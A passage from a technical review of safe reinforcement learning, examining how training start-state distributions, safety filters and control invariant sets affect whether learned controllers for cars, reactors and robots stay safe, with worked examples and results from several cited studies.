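where ρ is the training start-state distribution. Safe control looks for the largest set of start conditions Θ′ that a single policy can handle:

maximise |Θ′| such that some policy π has J(π, θ) = 0 for every θ in Θ′.

The two objectives agree when ρ gives positive probability to every part of the feasible set and training finds the exact optimum. In that case, the policy with the best average is also safe from practically every feasible start. The objectives differ when ρ omits feasible starts or when training stops short of the optimum, which it nearly always does.

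A uniform ρ does not solve the second problem. In an example from So and colleagues, the policy moves along a chain of H states, where it has to choose "right" at every state and fails as soon as it chooses "left". A policy that picks at random gets through a chain of three states one time in four, and a chain of ten states one time in 512. The variance of the estimated slope increases with the length of the chain. If several chains receive equal numbers of episodes, the policy for the longest chain has the noisiest updates and learns most slowly. Giving each chain episodes in proportion to this variance makes the noise equal. Each chain in this example has its own policy parameter, so progress on one doesn't help with another. A neural network shares parameters between states and may carry over some of what it learns from easy starts.

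### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), a method by So and colleagues, changes the distribution of training start states while the policy is learning. It works with standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they use in their experiments. Each round has five steps.

1. The program runs episodes from a mixture of starts. In the experiments, 2% come from the *base distribution* that the designer specified, 88% from an *explore distribution* and 10% from a *rehearsal buffer*.
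2. PPO updates the policy with these episodes.
3. The program records every start from which an episode stayed safe.
4. A *feasibility classifier*, which is a neural network that predicts whether a start is feasible, trains on the recorded starts and the latest episodes.
5. A second classifier predicts whether the current policy is safe from a given start. With its help, the program picks the recorded start from which the policy is now most likely to fail, and adds it to the rehearsal buffer.

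To draw from the explore distribution, the program samples from the base distribution and keeps only the starts that the feasibility classifier rates as infeasible. Some of these really are infeasible, but others are feasible starts that no policy has solved yet, and training on those can enlarge the policy's safe set. Without this step, a weak policy would fail from most hard starts, the record of safe starts would stay small, and training would keep returning to easy starts.

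As the first section explained, a safe run proves feasibility in a deterministic system, but a failure may be the policy's fault. So and colleagues therefore give the recorded safe starts extra weight. For a recorded start θ, the value that the classifier should learn is

[α p_D(θ) + (1 − α) s(θ) ρ(θ)] / [α p_D(θ) + (1 − α) ρ(θ)],

where p_D is the density of the recorded safe starts, ρ is now the density of starts in recent episodes, s(θ) is the current policy's chance of staying safe from θ, and α is a weight of 0.5. For an infeasible start the value is zero.

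Suppose a recorded start is equally dense in the record and among the starts of recent episodes, and the policy now always fails from it. The formula gives 0.5, which just meets the threshold for "feasible", so the start is still rated feasible because of the earlier success. If its density among recent episodes is twice its density in the record, the value falls to 1/3. The classifier then rates the start as infeasible, and the explore distribution includes it again. A classifier that fit the formula exactly would never rate an infeasible start as feasible, but a trained network only approximates the formula.

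ToyLevels, an example from So and colleagues, shows how little an average depends on a rare start. An agent falls at constant speed from the top of a map and must reach the bottom without touching the unsafe areas. It can shift left, shift right or do neither. The base distribution puts 90% of starts above an open area, 9.99% above an obstacle that no policy can avoid, and 0.01% above a narrow passage where a disturbance pushes the agent to the right. To get through the passage, the agent must move to the left of the disturbance and then keep shifting left.

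A policy that never gets through the passage is safe in 90% of episodes from the base distribution, and a perfect policy is safe in 90.01%. In 10,000 test episodes, the expected difference is one failure, while the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 30. Neither the training average nor an ordinary test would reveal the missing skill.

FGE makes the hard starts above the passage more frequent. Once the classifier rates the open area as feasible and the rest as infeasible, these starts make up 0.1% of the explore distribution. Since 88% of episodes start from that distribution, about one episode in 1,100 begins above the passage instead of one in 10,000. After the first safe run from such a start, the start can also enter the rehearsal buffer. Training on this example became unstable when So and colleagues removed the buffer.

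However, FGE cannot draw a start that has zero probability under the base distribution. ToyLevels and the other tasks test rare starts, and only a wider base distribution would help with excluded ones. For the car, the base distribution must include speeds above 20 m/s before FGE can find the fast starts.

### Coverage results

So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other ways of choosing training starts:

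- domain randomisation, which draws starts uniformly;
- a version of robust adversarial RL (RARL), in which a second policy learns to pick difficult starts;
- two curriculum methods, VDS and PLR, which favour starts that seem informative for learning;
- four methods from unsupervised environment design, a field that generates training situations suited to the current policy.

All of them used PPO with the same penalty for a violation, so the start-state distribution was the main difference between them. Besides ToyLevels, the tasks included a car on a circular track with other traffic, two simulated robots (a one-legged hopper and a cheetah) and an aircraft that has to stay in formation.

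FGE had the highest safety rate overall and reached nearly 100% coverage in these tasks. For starts that domain randomisation never solved, So and colleagues report that FGE achieved over 50% more coverage than the best existing method. RARL came second on these hard starts in three of five tasks, but it failed on the most starts that domain randomisation had handled. A policy can therefore improve on difficult starts while getting worse on easy ones, which an overall violation rate would not show.

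Two of the tasks show that FGE's gains come from training more on difficult situations. On the circular track, the controlled car occasionally has to overtake through a tight gap. FGE gave this maneuver far more training episodes than VDS did, and only the policy trained with FGE got through without a crash. The hopper has to recover when it starts at a gap between two platforms. Late in training, a third of FGE's samples were at the gap, and its policy learned to stay safe there, unlike the policy trained with VDS.

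The coverage figures depend on an estimate of the feasible set. So and colleagues count a start as feasible if any method stayed safe after starting there in any run, so the calculation omits feasible starts that no method solved. In every task except ToyLevels, FGE solved almost all the starts that only one method could solve. This definition therefore partly explains its score of nearly 100%. The comparison between methods is more informative because they all share the same estimate, although each result comes from only three training runs.

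Start states still matter when a controller is trained with a safe-RL algorithm. So and colleagues combined two safe-RL algorithms with either uniform starts or FGE on a version of ToyLevels in which the agent also had to limit its control effort. Both algorithms achieved better combinations of reward and coverage with FGE.

### The safety paradox

Many safe-RL algorithms also learn a *feasibility function*, which estimates how close each state is to a violation under the current policy. This estimate determines where the policy can pursue reward and where it must prioritize safety. Yang and colleagues found that the estimate can get worse as the policy gets safer, because there are fewer violations to learn from. They call this the *safety paradox*.

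Their main example is the constraint decay function

F(x) = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation and γ is a discount factor below 1. F is 1 if x already breaks the constraint, close to 0 if a violation is far away, and exactly 0 if none ever occurs. The simplest estimate F̂ is the average of γ^N over K runs from x. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected relative error satisfies

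E[|F̂ − F| / F] ≤ |ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ.

This bound applies to any state x outside the policy's safe set. It assumes that μ and σ are finite, which requires that the policy be certain to break the constraint eventually from x.

A second theorem connects the bound to the safety of the policy. It measures a state's distance from violation with a function that is zero exactly when the constraint is broken and that changes by only a limited amount per step. One policy is *safer* than another in a given state if it is less likely to reduce this distance in the next step. Yang and colleagues prove that σ is at least as large under the safer policy, if

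- the state lies outside both policies' safe sets and far enough from violation;
- both policies move closer to violation at least half the time;
- the time needed for the first stretch towards violation is only weakly correlated with the time needed for the rest.

A safer policy takes longer to fail, which increases both μ and σ, and the error bound increases with them. With γ = 0.97 and K = 100, the bound is about 6% for μ = 20 and σ = 5, but nearly 800% for μ = 100 and σ = 20.

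The actual error can be smaller than the bound. The bound's second term does not shrink as K grows, even though the average of γ^N converges to F with enough runs. If N is roughly normally distributed, the typical error in the same example rises from 1.5% to 6.7%, a much smaller increase than the bound's.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues train a *dual policy* to break the constraint while keeping its actions similar to those of the main policy. When the running share of states that the algorithm judges feasible exceeds 95%, the dual policy collects half of the training data, with the total amount unchanged. Because the dual policy visits different states, the algorithm reweights the dual policy's data by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities.

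Yang and colleagues tested feasible dual policy iteration on 14 Safety-Gymnasium environments, with five training runs each. Without the dual policy, steps that violated safety constraints made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all environments. Adding the dual policy made their share about ten times as high in most of them. It also brought estimation errors closer to zero in the four environments where they examined these errors.

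Training with the dual policy made the policies safer, but by different amounts across tasks. In a task where a simple robot drives to a goal past hazards, the average number of violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, and the return fell slightly, from 26.5 to 25.8. In a similar task where the robot pushes a box, violating steps fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but the variation between runs was larger than this difference. The simulated cheetah had no violations to two decimal places with or without the dual policy. More violating data did not always make the policies safer. When the dual policy became active at a feasible share of 50% instead of 95%, the average normalised cost over eight environments rose from 0.003 to 0.020.

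Yang and colleagues did not restrict the start states in these experiments, so applying their result to restricted starts is an inference. The inference is plausible because easy starts also make violations rare. But the theorem compares estimates from K runs at the same state, whereas restricting the starts can leave a state with no runs. The theorem also depends on randomness in the time to failure. For the car with a fixed braking level, this time is the same in every run from a given start, so σ is zero. A single run would give the exact value of F at that start, but that run may never happen if starts are restricted.

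A dual policy can replace some of the missing starts. Starting from d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s, it could let the car roll towards the obstacle and collect data at all closer distances, at speeds up to 20 m/s. If the car can only brake, the policy could not reach speeds above 20 m/s, so the designer would have to add those faster states to the start region.

### Under a cost budget, the best policy depends on the starts

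In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the start-state distribution matters even if training finds the exact optimum. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the optimal policy depends on where episodes start, and that often no single policy is optimal for all states.

An example with two start states shows why. A car starts on either a dry road or an icy one, and the policy chooses to drive fast or slowly for one step. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and has an expected cost of 0.02 on the dry road and 0.20 on ice. Driving slowly has a reward and cost of 0. The expected cost may not exceed 0.05.

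Without the budget, driving fast would be best in both states, whatever the start-state distribution. The best policy under the budget uses its permitted cost on the dry road first, where each unit of reward incurs less cost, and the remainder determines how often it can drive fast on ice.

| Share of icy starts | Best choice on the dry road | Best choice on ice | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
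| 10% | always fast | always fast | 1.00 |
| 50% | always fast | fast 40% of the time | 0.70 |
| 100% | no effect | fast 25% of the time | 0.25 |

The icy road is equally dangerous in every row, but the best action on it changes because the other starts use more or less of the cost budget. The policy for 10% icy starts has an expected cost of 0.11 when half the starts are icy, more than twice the budget. If training never starts on ice, the policy's behaviour there doesn't affect its reward or cost, so any choice is optimal. Requiring that the car never crash, instead of limiting its expected cost, would rule out driving fast in both states, as long as both can occur.

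In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study how much the best achievable reward can change when the start-state distribution changes. They solve the problem once for a distribution β₀ and derive three upper bounds on V\*(β₁), the best reward under another distribution β₁.

The tightest bound in their experiments uses linear programming duality. The solution for β₀ gives a price λ for each unit of cost and a value W(s) for each start state s. For a cost budget ξ, the bound is

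V\*(β₁) ≤ Σ β₁(s) W(s) + λξ.

The bound holds because the start-state distribution appears in the dual problem's objective but not in its constraints. The Lagrange multiplier and the values for β₀ therefore remain feasible for β₁, and any feasible solution of the dual gives an upper bound.

In the road example with 50% icy starts, λ = 5 because a unit of cost on ice yields 1/0.20 = 5 units of reward. This gives W = 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9 for the dry road and W = 0 for ice. For a share p of icy starts, the bound is (1 − p) × 0.9 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.15 − 0.9p. The bound is exact at p = 100%, where it equals 0.25, and slightly too high at p = 10%, where it equals 1.06 and the true value is 1.

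Another bound is V\*(β₀) plus a constant times the distance between the two distributions. The third relies on V\* being concave in the start-state distribution. It combines the best reward from uniform starts with the best reward from each single start state, so it requires solving the problem once for each state and once for the uniform distribution. Tercan and Ozay compared the bounds on 100 random problems with 100 states each. For the start-state distributions furthest from β₀, the median gaps between each bound and the true value were as follows.

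| Bound | Problems to solve | Median gap | Also gives a lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality | 1 | 0.3% | no |
| Distance between distributions | 1 | 9.1% | yes |
| Concavity | 101 | 61% | yes |

These bounds apply to the best policy's reward and do not show whether an existing policy stays within its budget. That is simpler to check, because the mixture formula from the previous section gives a fixed policy's expected cost under β₁. Knowing the expected cost from each start is enough to work out all the start-state distributions for which the policy is acceptable, but the starts that training left out must be included.

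Tercan and Ozay also show that training from a narrow range of start states can produce a policy that exceeds its limits when started elsewhere. They simulated a pendulum that has to balance upright above water, with one limit on time submerged and another on energy use. A policy optimised for starts near the top exceeded the energy limit under most other start-state distributions. The pendulum needs very little torque when it starts near the top, so the policy could use a lot of torque in other states without much effect on its average energy use.

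They then drew 100 random start-state distributions and counted how often each policy stayed within both limits and within 0.01 of the best possible reward. The policy for starts near the top did so for 33 distributions, the policy for uniform starts for 51, and a policy optimised for starts at the bottom for one. This last policy stayed within the limits more widely, but it restricted torque so much that it lost too much reward. Training from hard states can therefore make a policy more conservative than necessary.

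### Earlier experiments with varied start states

Experiments from 2018 onwards had shown that trained policies can depend heavily on their start states, but most of them measured reward instead of violations.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with between 1 and 100 random seeds, each of which fixed the start of an episode, and tested them on 100 other seeds. For Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself up, about 10 training seeds were enough for the policy to do well on new starts, and for the ball-throwing arm, 5 were enough. When they added four more target boxes and told the policy which one to aim at, it still did clearly worse on new starts than on its training starts after training with 100 seeds. For CartPole, they found no such gap when the policy received the four numbers that describe the state, but a clear one when it worked from images. The number of starts a policy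 needs therefore depends on the task and on what the policy observes, and a wide range of starts helps little if training draws only a few from it.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) placed agents trained on the Atari game Amidar in states they would not normally reach. The agents made poor decisions even in states that differed only slightly from familiar ones, although the researchers had not picked these states to be difficult. A small gap between training and test starts can therefore cause failures.

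The effect also depends on the robot. Among Reda and colleagues' walking robots, wider starts hurt the two-legged walker far more than HalfCheetah.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tests something closer to a handover between controllers by starting a trained agent from states in the middle of other trained agents' runs. A simulated humanoid that failed in 3.9% of ordinary test episodes failed from 81.6% of these states. Other agents had passed through the same states while performing well, so infeasible starts are unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. Lan and colleagues also found that starting some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training cut the failure rate of another RL algorithm to less than a third in most settings.

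FGE's 2026 results distinguish infeasible starts from starts that the policy has failed to learn, which these experiments mostly did not do. They also show that the difficulty persists when the training distribution includes the hard starts but rarely samples them.

### When narrow starts help

Narrow training starts can also help an agent learn. If the agent receives a reward only when it completes a task, it may never succeed from a distant start and so has nothing to learn from. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore began training right next to the goal. Their program took random actions from the current starts to find new ones nearby. It kept those from which the policy succeeded sometimes but not always, and repeated the process as the policy improved, so the starts gradually spread away from the goal. With this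 method, simulated robot arms learned tasks such as putting a ring on a peg and inserting a key, which are very hard to learn from distant starts alone.

The chain example from So and colleagues gives another reason why this can work. A policy that chooses at random gets through all ten states once in 512 attempts on average, but one time in four if it starts at the eighth state. The gradient estimate is also less noisy on the shorter chain, so training can improve the last few choices first and then move the start back.

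Bo and colleagues also restricted the training starts on their reactor, partly to make better use of each sample. Their reason for leaving out infeasible starts applies throughout training, while the argument for leaving out hard but feasible starts applies only until the policy can learn from them.

Narrow starts are therefore compatible with broad safety if they are only one stage of training. For the car, a designer could begin with d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s, where the policy quickly learns to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and then widen the starts to the whole feasible set. There, braking below 6 m/s² leads to crashes, so training favours 6 m/s². If training ends after the first stage, the policy may stay at 4 m/s².

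A policy trained in stages can forget what it learned earlier. When So and colleagues removed the rehearsal buffer from FGE on the circular track, the policy failed from more of the starts that a policy trained with domain randomisation could handle. A curriculum should therefore keep some easy starts as it adds harder ones. Fine-tuning that concentrates on known failures carries the same risk, and König and colleagues' program draws half of its episodes from the usual starts.

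A permanently narrow start region can still be adequate. The episodes may reach all the relevant states anyway, as they do when a robot passes many hazards in a long run, or the policy may generalise well, as HalfCheetah's did. Checking whether either applies requires a test with wider starts, because the training results look the same when neither does.

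## Safety during training, safety of the learned policy and safety guaranteed at deployment

Papers on safe RL use "safe" to describe the training process, the learned policy, or the complete deployed system. Safety in one of these senses does not imply safety in another. Training without any violations can produce a policy that crashes when run alone. The same policy can run without violations behind a *safety filter*, which checks each action at run time and replaces those it classifies as unsafe.

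### Three claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence | Start states that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Few violations while learning | A count over all training episodes, including the earliest | Training starts |
| The final policy is safe unaided | Test episodes with learning and the safety filter switched off | Test starts |
| The deployed system is provably safe | A proof, and a check that its assumptions hold for the real system | Starts that the proof covers, compared with deployment starts |

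Safety violations during training matter most when a policy learns on real equipment. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* uses the term *safe exploration* for this case and requires every intermediate policy to be safe, whereas general safe RL requires only the final policy to be safe. Safe exploration is unnecessary when training in an accurate simulator, because a crash there damages nothing.

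A policy can complete training without violating a constraint even if it only ever operates in a tiny region. The method in *On the Equilibrium* starts from a small region known to be safe, collects data there, and uses the data to extend the region. It assumes a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states. In a simple task with a true limit of 1.73, the method found all the feasible state-action pairs after eight rounds. When the researchers set the assumed limit to 2.5, exploration stopped after one round, having found 0.84% of them. The paper reports no constraint violations in its experiments, so this difference would not show up in a violation count.

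Some guarantees about training apply only to an average over start states. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents an algorithm that can stop at any time and return a safe policy. If the current policy is safe and each update uses enough episodes, the next policy is also safe with a probability that the user chooses. "Safe" here means meeting a CMDP-style budget on average over start states, so every policy in a training run could meet this budget and still crash from a small group of starts. The chosen probability also applies to each update separately, so at 99.9% per update, the chance that all policies in a run of 100 updates are safe may be as low as 90%.

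An evaluator has to test the final policy without the protections it had in training to show that it is safe unaided. A proof about the deployed system usually covers the policy and the filter together, and may not apply to the policy alone. The reactor study from the first section has both kinds of results.

### A reactor trained inside its control invariant set

*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account of this study. The simulated reactor is a stirred tank in which a chemical reaction releases heat and a cooling jacket removes it. The state consists of the reactant concentration, which must stay between 0 and 1 mol/L, and the reactor temperature, which must stay between 345 and 355 K. The policy sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K.

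For this system, Bo and colleagues could compute the feasible set, which is the largest control invariant set within the physical limits. It spans the whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range. If the concentration is too low or too high, no coolant temperature can prevent an eventual violation of the limits.

They used the set in three ways during training:

- **Start states.** All 10,000 training episodes began inside the set.
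- **Reward.** Each step earned 10,000 points if the next state was in the set and lost 1,000 points if it was not.
- **State reset.** If an action took the reactor out of the set, the program put the reactor back into its previous state and continued the episode.

They said they restricted the starts and used the state reset because episodes that start outside the largest set teach little about staying safe.

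Suppose the car from the previous sections is 34 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the policy chooses a braking level every half second. To stay in the feasible set, the car must brake at 5.57 m/s² or more for the next half second. If the policy chooses 4 m/s², the car ends up 24.5 m away at 18 m/s and would need 27 m to stop. The program then deducts the penalty and performs a state reset, which puts the car back at 34 m and 20 m/s. A policy that picks levels at random between 0 and 6 m/s² needs about 14 attempts on average to get past this state.

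The state reset therefore changes which states the policy trains on, much as a different start-state distribution would. The policy gets repeated attempts at the states where it makes mistakes, near the edge of the set. A description of the training starts is incomplete without the reset rule, because two studies could draw the same initial states and still train on very different ones.

State resets also affect how to count violations in training. If the program undoes every unsafe step, no training episode continues from outside the set, so a log of the states at which the policy acted would contain no violations, however many unsafe actions the policy chose. The count should include the steps that the program undid. On a real reactor, each of them would have been a real departure from the set, because an operator cannot return the tank to the temperature it had six seconds earlier. *On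 the Equilibrium* assumes that an interaction with the real system, once begun, must continue until the task is finished.

### How often the policies failed unaided

Bo and colleagues repeated the training 20 times and tested each policy in 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. The policies did not learn during these tests, and their actions went to the simulated reactor without a safety filter. An episode counted as a failure if the reactor left the control invariant set.

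On average, the policies failed in 8.42% of episodes. The best policy failed in 0.02% and the worst in 13.90%, and nine of the 20 failed in more than 10%. With 10,000 episodes per policy, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points at a rate of 8%, so most of this spread comes from real differences between the policies. They all used the same algorithm, start region and reward. A paper that reported only the best run would have given a failure rate of 0.02%.

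Bo and colleagues write that the policy learned in offline training may not guarantee stability, by which they mean staying inside the set, because training cannot cover every situation. The failure rates confirm that the policy can leave the set even though training never continues from outside it.

To interpret the 8.42%, we need to know where the test episodes began, but neither this account nor the shorter conference paper by Bo and colleagues states how they drew the 10,000 test starts. Any start outside the set counts as a failure for every policy, and the best policy failed only twice. So if all the policies faced the same starts, at most two of the 10,000 were outside the set.

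This means that practically all the starts were feasible, that the failures were avoidable, and that the test covered the same region as the training starts. The 8.42% failure rate is comparable to the 6.7% for the car that brakes at 5 m/s² from the feasible set, rather than the 30% from the whole rectangle. The distribution of starts within the region is unknown. If most were in the middle, the failure rate near the edge could be much higher.

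### The comparison with training outside the set

Bo and colleagues also trained policies without using the control invariant set and tested them from the same 10,000 start states. They again counted leaving the set as failure.

| Failure rate by number of training episodes | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the set | 8.42% | 8.30% | 6.55% | 5.52% | 4.84% |
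| Trained without the set | 34.30% | 25.84% | 19.83% | 16.56% | 14.58% |

Policies trained without the set failed more often after 50,000 episodes than policies trained with it did after 10,000. From 20,000 episodes onwards, the failure rate without the set was consistently about three times the rate with it. This gap is much larger than variation between runs would explain. The failure rates of the 20 policies trained with the set for 10,000 episodes have a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, so their average has a standard error of about one point. The improvement from 8.42% to 8.30% is well within this error.

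The experiment supports the use of the control invariant set as a package, but it does not isolate the effect of the start states. When Bo and colleagues removed the set, they changed three things at once:

| | With the set | Without the set |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Inside the set | Anywhere within the physical limits |
| Penalty | When the reactor leaves the set | When the reactor breaks a physical limit |
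| State reset | When the reactor leaves the set | When the reactor breaks a physical limit |

The difference in the penalty could account for part of the gap. In the car example, a penalty based on the feasible set arrives as soon as braking can no longer prevent a collision, while one based on the physical limit arrives only at the collision itself, which may be more than two seconds later. The algorithm then has to identify which of several earlier actions caused the crash. A policy trained with the earlier penalty might therefore learn faster even if both policies trained from identical starts.

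The reset rule may have widened the gap further. If an episode begins outside the set, the reactor eventually reaches a state from which every action breaks a physical limit. The rule then returns it to that state after every action, with a penalty each time, until the episode ends. Some of the data from training without the set therefore probably came from states where the policy's choice of action made no difference. Because the effect of the reset depends on the start states here, adding separate estimates of the two effects would not give their combined effect.

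As a rough calculation, suppose that the set fills at least a fifth of the physical range and that training without the set drew starts uniformly from this range. A policy trained without the set for 50,000 episodes then had at least 10,000 feasible starts, as many as a policy trained with the set for 10,000 episodes. But its failure rate was 14.58%, compared with 8.42% for the policy trained with the set. Under these assumptions, a shortage of feasible starts cannot explain the whole gap. The rest could come from the penalty, the reset rule, or episodes that were bound to fail and disrupted learning.

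The test criterion also favoured training with the set, because policies trained that way had learned to meet the same condition. The criterion is sensible in principle, since a violation is unavoidable once the system leaves the largest control invariant set. But computers can only approximate the set, and if the computed set is slightly too small, a policy trained on the physical limits could operate safely just outside it and still count as failing. If the results also included the share of episodes that broke a physical limit, they would show whether this happened.

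To measure the effect of the start states, an experiment would have to vary them while keeping the reward and the reset rule fixed, as the next section describes.

### The safety supervisor and its proof

For deployment, Bo and colleagues add a safety filter that they call the safety supervisor. It uses a model of the reactor to look one step ahead:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The model predicts the next state.
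3. If the predicted state is in the control invariant set, the supervisor applies the action.
4. If it is not, the program retrains the policy on this mistake, and the policy proposes a new action for the same state.
5. If a fixed number of updates does not produce a safe action, the supervisor takes one from a backup table.

The designer can take the actions for the backup table from a simpler controller, find them by random search, or get them from the algorithm that calculates the set, since some of these algorithms also return the safe actions for each state.

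Bo and colleagues tested the supervisor with one of the 20 policies. The policy failed in 7.91% of episodes on its own and in none of 10,000 episodes with the supervisor. This agrees with a proof by induction that the reactor's state never leaves the control invariant set.

- At the start, x₀ is in R by assumption.
- If x_k is in R, the definition of a control invariant set ensures that some allowed action keeps the next state in R. The supervisor finds such an action and applies it, so x_{k+1} is in R.

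Repeating the second step gives x_k in R for all k ≥ 0. Since R lies within the physical limits, the reactor never exceeds them, provided several conditions hold.

**The system starts inside the set.** This restricts the start states in deployment as well as in tests. If a share ε of deployment starts lies outside the set, the proof shows only that the violation rate is at most ε.

A small set makes this restriction more severe. Suppose the car's supervisor uses the set d ≥ v²/6 and takes over 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The car would still be outside the set after half a second of full braking, so the supervisor cannot approve any action, even though full braking would stop the car in about 33 m. *On the Equilibrium* describes the constraints of existing safety filters as usually too restrictive, which leads to unreasonably small feasible regions and overly cautious policies.

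The proof assumes that the set is control invariant and the model is correct. The supervisor checks a predicted state, so the prediction must match what the system does. In the simulation, the supervisor and the reactor use the same equations, so the 10,000 episodes without a failure test the program but not whether the equations describe a real reactor.

Bo and colleagues' safety guarantee assumes that the supervisor finds a safe action in time. Their theorem allows unlimited policy updates at each step and requires the policy to keep exploring, so that it eventually tries a safe action. In their study, however, the reactor needs a new action every six seconds, and they estimate that this leaves time for about two updates when the supervisor also has to account for disturbances. In practice, the guarantee therefore depends on the backup table, which must contain a safe action for every state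 in the set that the reactor can reach.

Random search could fail even without a time limit. For a car exactly on the boundary d = v²/12, the only safe action is full braking. A search that samples braking levels from a continuous range has zero probability of picking it, unless the program reduces higher values to the maximum.

The proof does not depend on how well the policy has learned to control the reactor. Even a policy that picked actions at random would stay in the set if the supervisor always had a safe action available. This is consistent with later tests by Bo and colleagues, who trained three policies with different rewards, two of which included economic goals, and ran each with the supervisor for 500 episodes. None left the set. Having no failures with a supervisor is therefore not evidence that the policy is safe without one, or that its training starts were well chosen.

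However, the supervisor improved the policy by retraining it whenever it proposed an unsafe action. When Bo and colleagues tested the policy after the 10,000 supervised episodes, its failure rate had dropped from 7.91% to 0.02%. By comparison, increasing offline training from 10,000 to 50,000 episodes only reduced the average failure rate from 8.42% to 4.84%. The supervisor was probably more effective because it concentrated the extra training on states where the policy still made mistakes, as Feasibility-Guided Exploration does with start states. But the 0.02% result comes from a single policy, and one of the 20 original policies had already reached that rate without the supervisor.

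### Disturbances that the model does not predict

If the next state also depends on an unknown disturbance, the proof requires a *robust control invariant set* in addition to a correct average prediction. Every state in this set has an action that keeps the next state in the set under all disturbances within a known range. Suppose full braking slows the car at 5 to 6 m/s², depending on how wet the road is. The robust set is then d ≥ v²/10, which is about 93% of the feasible set for a dry road.

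Bo and colleagues let the concentration and temperature of the liquid that flows into the reactor vary by up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K. They describe the robust set by a number of straight boundaries, written as Ax ≤ b. For each proposed action u, the supervisor looks for the disturbance w that pushes the next state furthest across any of these boundaries:

J* = max over w of the largest entry of A f(x, u, w) − b,

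where f is the reactor model. If J* ≤ 0, even the worst disturbance leaves the reactor inside the set, and the supervisor applies the action. One such search took 0.20 seconds on average, and each policy update needed ten of them.

With this check, there were again no failures in 10,000 episodes. When the supervisor checked only the undisturbed prediction instead of the worst case, the reactor left the set in 28 episodes, or 0.28%. In each one, the supervisor approved an action for which the predicted next state was inside the set but the actual one was not.

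The 0.28% depends on the distribution of the disturbances, which Bo and colleagues drew uniformly from the permitted range. If real disturbances are often close to its limits, the simpler supervisor would probably fail more often. The proof for the robust supervisor holds for any distribution within the range, but not for disturbances outside it.

Without any supervisor, policies trained with the robust set failed in 6.41% of episodes, compared with 8.42% in the undisturbed case. The robust set is smaller, which changed both the training starts and the definition of failure, so the lower rate does not show that disturbances make the reactor easier to control. For training without the robust set, Bo and colleagues give the same 34.30% as in the earlier test. They may have carried the figure over, in which case the 34.30% and the 6.41% refer to different sets.

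### Testing a policy after removing its filter

A safety filter can also protect a policy while it learns. But if the filter corrects every unsafe action, the policy never experiences the consequences and may not learn to avoid such actions. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with S-3PO, an algorithm that keeps the filter on during training but penalizes the policy for the safety violations that would have occurred without it.

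The filter relies on a *safety index* φ, a function of the state that combines the distance to an obstacle with how fast this distance is changing. A value above zero signals danger. When the policy proposes an action a in state s, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe action a*. The *imaginary cost* is the difference that this correction makes to the index one step later:

Δφ = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a*)).

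For the car, we can use φ = v²/12 − d, the stopping distance at full braking minus the available distance. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 34 m available and the policy proposes braking at 4 m/s², φ would be 27 − 24.5 = 2.5 after half a second. The filter raises the braking to 5.57 m/s², which gives φ = 0. The imaginary cost is 2.5 because, without the correction, the car would be 2.5 m short of the distance it needs to stop.

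S-3PO maximises reward while limiting the expected maximum imaginary cost in an episode. Earlier methods penalised the policy for the size of the filter's correction, a − a*. Sun and colleagues compared the two costs in a task with four hazards, and the policy trained with the imaginary cost had fewer violations. This makes sense because the same small change in an action can greatly affect safety in one state and barely affect it in another.

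After each training round of 30,000 steps, Sun and colleagues switched the filter off and tested the policy for 10,000 steps. The simulated robots, which ranged from a simple wheeled one to a four-legged one, had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars. S-3PO had no violations during training with the filter, and its average cost per episode was near zero in the tests without it. The filter intervened less often as training went on, whereas it kept intervening throughout for a policy trained without the imaginary cost.

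This procedure separates the claim about training from the claim about the final policy. Violations rose slightly, from zero with the filter to nearly zero without it. A test of 10,000 steps is short, since episodes in these tasks last up to 1,000 steps and the test may contain as few as ten.

Sun and colleagues prove that if an episode starts from a state with φ ≤ 0 and its imaginary cost never rises above zero, the filter never intervenes. The policy would then follow the same path without the filter and be equally safe. The proof assumes a deterministic system and an exact model, and it applies to one start state at a time. If the imaginary cost is at or below zero only on average, the filtered and unfiltered paths can differ. Sun and colleagues leave this case to future work.

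A filter can therefore be inactive because the starts are easy. With the restricted starts from the previous section (d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s), braking at 4 m/s² and at 6 m/s² both have an imaginary cost of zero, so this cost does not favor the stronger braking during training. Starting some episodes near the edge of the filter's safe region would reveal the difference between the two.

The filter also narrows the range of states the policy visits during training. If the filter keeps the car inside d ≥ v²/6 throughout, the policy collects no data from the feasible states closer to the obstacle. It learns from the imaginary cost not to leave the region, but not how to recover if a disturbance pushes the car out. An unaided test should include starts in those closer states whenever the policy could encounter them in use.

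### Policies that failed on new patients

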